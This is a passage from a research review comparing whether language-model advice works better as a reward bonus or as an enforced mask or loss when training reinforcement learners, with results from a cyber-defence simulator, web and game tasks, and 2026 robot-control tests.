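A hint with a match bonus did not help early training. An analysis of the learner's choices found no sign that it had discovered what the hint meant, which the bonus was supposed to encourage. A hint with a mask started well but fell below plain PPO once the mask was removed. Only the mask with an auxiliary loss both started well and made a smooth transition when the mask was removed, though plain PPO again caught up at about episode 170.

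They then replaced this adviser with Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, a small language model trained on security texts. It was the best of four candidates but had scored only 45.5 out of 100 on their test questions about the network, in the better of two formats. The mask and the loss stayed at full strength for 32 episodes and reached zero by episode 64.

A learner trained on single recommendations became far too confident. After 80 episodes of training only on the adviser's choices, it assigned 99.96% probability to one action, whereas an agent that had trained on its own for 10,000 episodes assigned 55% to its most likely action. At 99.96%, a learner would try another action less than once in 2,048 steps on average, so it would have little chance of discovering a better one. Tholl and colleagues think this overconfidence explains why the results varied so much between runs later in training.

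They reduced the problem by converting the model's output into a probability for every action. The early score was then about 55, compared with 25 for plain PPO, though as before, this mostly reflects the adviser's play. Just after the guidance ended, when the learner was acting alone, the score was about 68, compared with 59 for the version with single recommendations. The learner reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than plain PPO, and the two ended at a similar level.

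Tholl and colleagues never tried the bonus with the language model because they had already eliminated it in the tests with the other adviser. The experiment therefore doesn't show that masks and loss terms suit language models better than bonuses do.

### Opposite results from similar simulators

Tholl and colleagues saw no effect from a bonus of 2.5, while learners given a bonus of 0.01 in *Ask the Expert* outscored plain PPO throughout training. Both experiments used PPO and CC2 but differed in almost everything else.

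| | Tholl and colleagues, August 2025 | Martinez and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A reinforcement-learning agent | A language model, plus a hand-written default |
| When it advised | Every step | 13 calls per run, with stored answers |
| What earned a bonus | One action, or any other on the same machine | Actions in four ranked tiers for each machine |
| Size of the bonus | 2.5 or 1.0 | 0.01 at most, before any rescaling |
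| How long it lasted | 40 episodes, or fading by 10% per training interval | Until the advice expired, then a weaker default |
| Length of training | 500 episodes | 300,000 steps |
| Compared with | Plain PPO, a mask, a loss term and a hint | Plain PPO and potential-based shaping |

The two experiments differ in too many ways for their results to contradict each other or to show whether rewarding advice works better than enforcing it. Martinez and colleagues did not test a mask, an override or a loss term, so their system might have done better or worse with the same advice in one of those forms.

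No study in this comparison gives one language model's recommendations to some learners as a bonus and to others as an override or mask. The highway study comes closest, because it used the same two language models either to drive the car or to score a learner's driving. But the learner received scores rather than recommendations, the driving and scoring prompts contained different information, and no learner trained under the language models' control.

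Researchers could compare the two methods directly without much difficulty. They could save a language model's recommendations for a large set of situations, then use them to train otherwise identical learners, rewarding some for following the advice and forcing others to follow it. They would need to score the learners both during the advice and after it ends, because a score earned while the advice overrides a learner's choices is little evidence of what the learner has learned.

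### How often a learner tries the recommended action

Bonuses are probably weak partly because a learner receives them only for actions it tries. A learner that picks evenly among the 145 actions in CC2 will choose the recommended one on about 14 of the 2,048 steps in an *Ask the Expert* rollout and receive no bonus on the rest. An auxiliary loss uses the recommendation on every step, and an override executes it on every step.

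Those 14 tries are also spread over many situations, so the learner might restore one server at the right moment in a few of them and hardly ever get the same lesson twice.

The smaller bonus of 1.0 was meant to help by rewarding near misses, but it may have blurred the message. Each machine has 11 actions, so an untrained learner picks one of the other ten about 141 times per rollout. It would earn about 141 points for doing something else to the right machine, and only 35 for doing what the adviser recommended. (These counts are approximate. Tholl and colleagues encoded the recommendation in seven bits, which can distinguish only 128 actions, so they apparently used a shorter list.)

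PPO's clipping then slows the learner down. If each update raises an action's probability by 20%, an action that starts at 1 in 145 (0.7%) reaches only 1.7% after five updates and takes 24 to reach 50%. In one version of the August study, the bonus stopped after five training intervals. If each interval was one update, the bonus ended before it could have changed much. This is a rough estimate, because PPO can overshoot its clipping band. The auxiliary loss isn't limited by clipping, which would help explain how the learners trained with it matched the adviser by episode 20.

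*Ask the Expert* reduces the problem because its bonuses last much longer and cover several actions on each machine. If each of the four tiers held one action, an untrained learner would earn some bonus on a given machine about 56 times per rollout. The bonuses could therefore plausibly have an effect eventually, but this doesn't explain why a bonus of 0.01 has one so early. The hand-written default or reward normalisation may partly explain the early effect.

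The sampling problem is smaller in tasks with few actions. Mountain car has only three, so a learner tries the recommended one a third of the time even at the start, which may be why reward shaping still helped a little there. The problem also shrinks during training, because a policy that already favours the recommended action collects the bonus regularly, but by then the learner needs less advice.

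### Acting and judging in 2024

In a different comparison, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model should choose the actions itself or supply the reward that trains a learner. Their tasks covered web pages (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and the robot arm in Meta-World.

The first experiments used no reward from the task and compared direct scores, a reward model trained on comparisons, reward programs and embedding similarity. Only the reward model trained on comparisons gave useful rewards on all four kinds of task. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Reward programs depended on having the state available as named variables.

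In a small grid world, the reward learned from comparisons rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. The agent could therefore connect each useful action to a reward that soon followed, and it succeeded much earlier than an agent rewarded only at the goal.

The researchers also compared the best reward method with having GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, choose every action. GPT-4o matched the trained learners on the web tasks but did poorly on most of the others. The rewards came from weaker models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images, so the comparison changed both the adviser and its role. Although GPT-4o was the stronger model, it had the harder job, and the learners could practise each task at length, while GPT-4o had only its instructions, some example solutions and a chance to criticise its own answers.

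To find out why GPT-4o struggled, Klissarov and colleagues tested how well a language model could link actions to their effects. In one test, the model was given an observation and an action and had to pick the real next observation. In the other, it was given two successive observations and had to pick the action that connected them. Each question had two options, with the wrong one chosen at random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model did rather poorly on both tests, which suggests that it could recognize progress but could not work out which actions would produce it. This explanation did not fit Wordle well, so something else must have limited the model there.

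Further training could fill some of the gaps. On one robot task, learners trained on PaliGemma's judgements succeeded only 15% of the time. Training PaliGemma on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o improved its judgements enough for the learners to do much better, and it kept nearly all its general abilities. Training PaliGemma to choose the robot's actions also worked, and may be better if only task performance matters, but the model lost much of its earlier knowledge.

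### Language models as controllers in 2026

The 2024 result is now a poor guide to what language models can do as controllers. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (May 2026), Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a complete policy as a Python program. The prompt describes the observations, actions and reward, but not how the environment responds. The model writes ten programs, and the software runs each one in the task and sends the best one back to the model with its results for another round.

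These programs matched or beat the best standard learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments. In 11 of them, the method needed less than a tenth as many steps in the environment. The model may have done well partly because it already knew some of the environments, many of which are public. In an early test, it reproduced a maze from the maze's published documentation, so the researchers built a new one. They also made five random grid worlds with unexplained hazards. For these, the model wrote programs that estimated the effects of moves from experience and then planned a route. It matched the standard algorithms on all five, though neither approach came close to the best result on the two hardest.

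In those two tasks, the agent has to visit two special squares in the right order before reaching the goal earns any reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill added this fact to the prompt, the model wrote a program that visited the squares in that order. One sentence of advice was enough, although it would take some effort to turn that sentence into a bonus or a mask.

The four failures were all in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on tasks where the program has to set the force at each joint. The programs did well on Meta-World's robot arm, where each action sets the hand's movement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar pattern in its own robot tests. Language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

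By November 2026, language models could do a lot with a whole humanoid robot, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

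Success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Progress is also fast on physical robots, which are harder. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports tests on real two-armed robots by the robotics company XDOF. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, with 30 attempts per task. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had completed 19.6% two months earlier. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

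None of these tests includes a learner that takes advice, so they do not compare rewarding advice with enforcing it. They do weaken an argument for rewarding it that was strong in 2024, when a language model could often recognise good behaviour but not produce it. Enforcing a recommendation does less harm when the recommendation is usually right.

There are still practical reasons to train a separate learner. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But the robots are still slow, the most capable systems cost the most to run, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. A small trained policy avoids the delay and the running costs, as does a program that a language model wrote in advance.
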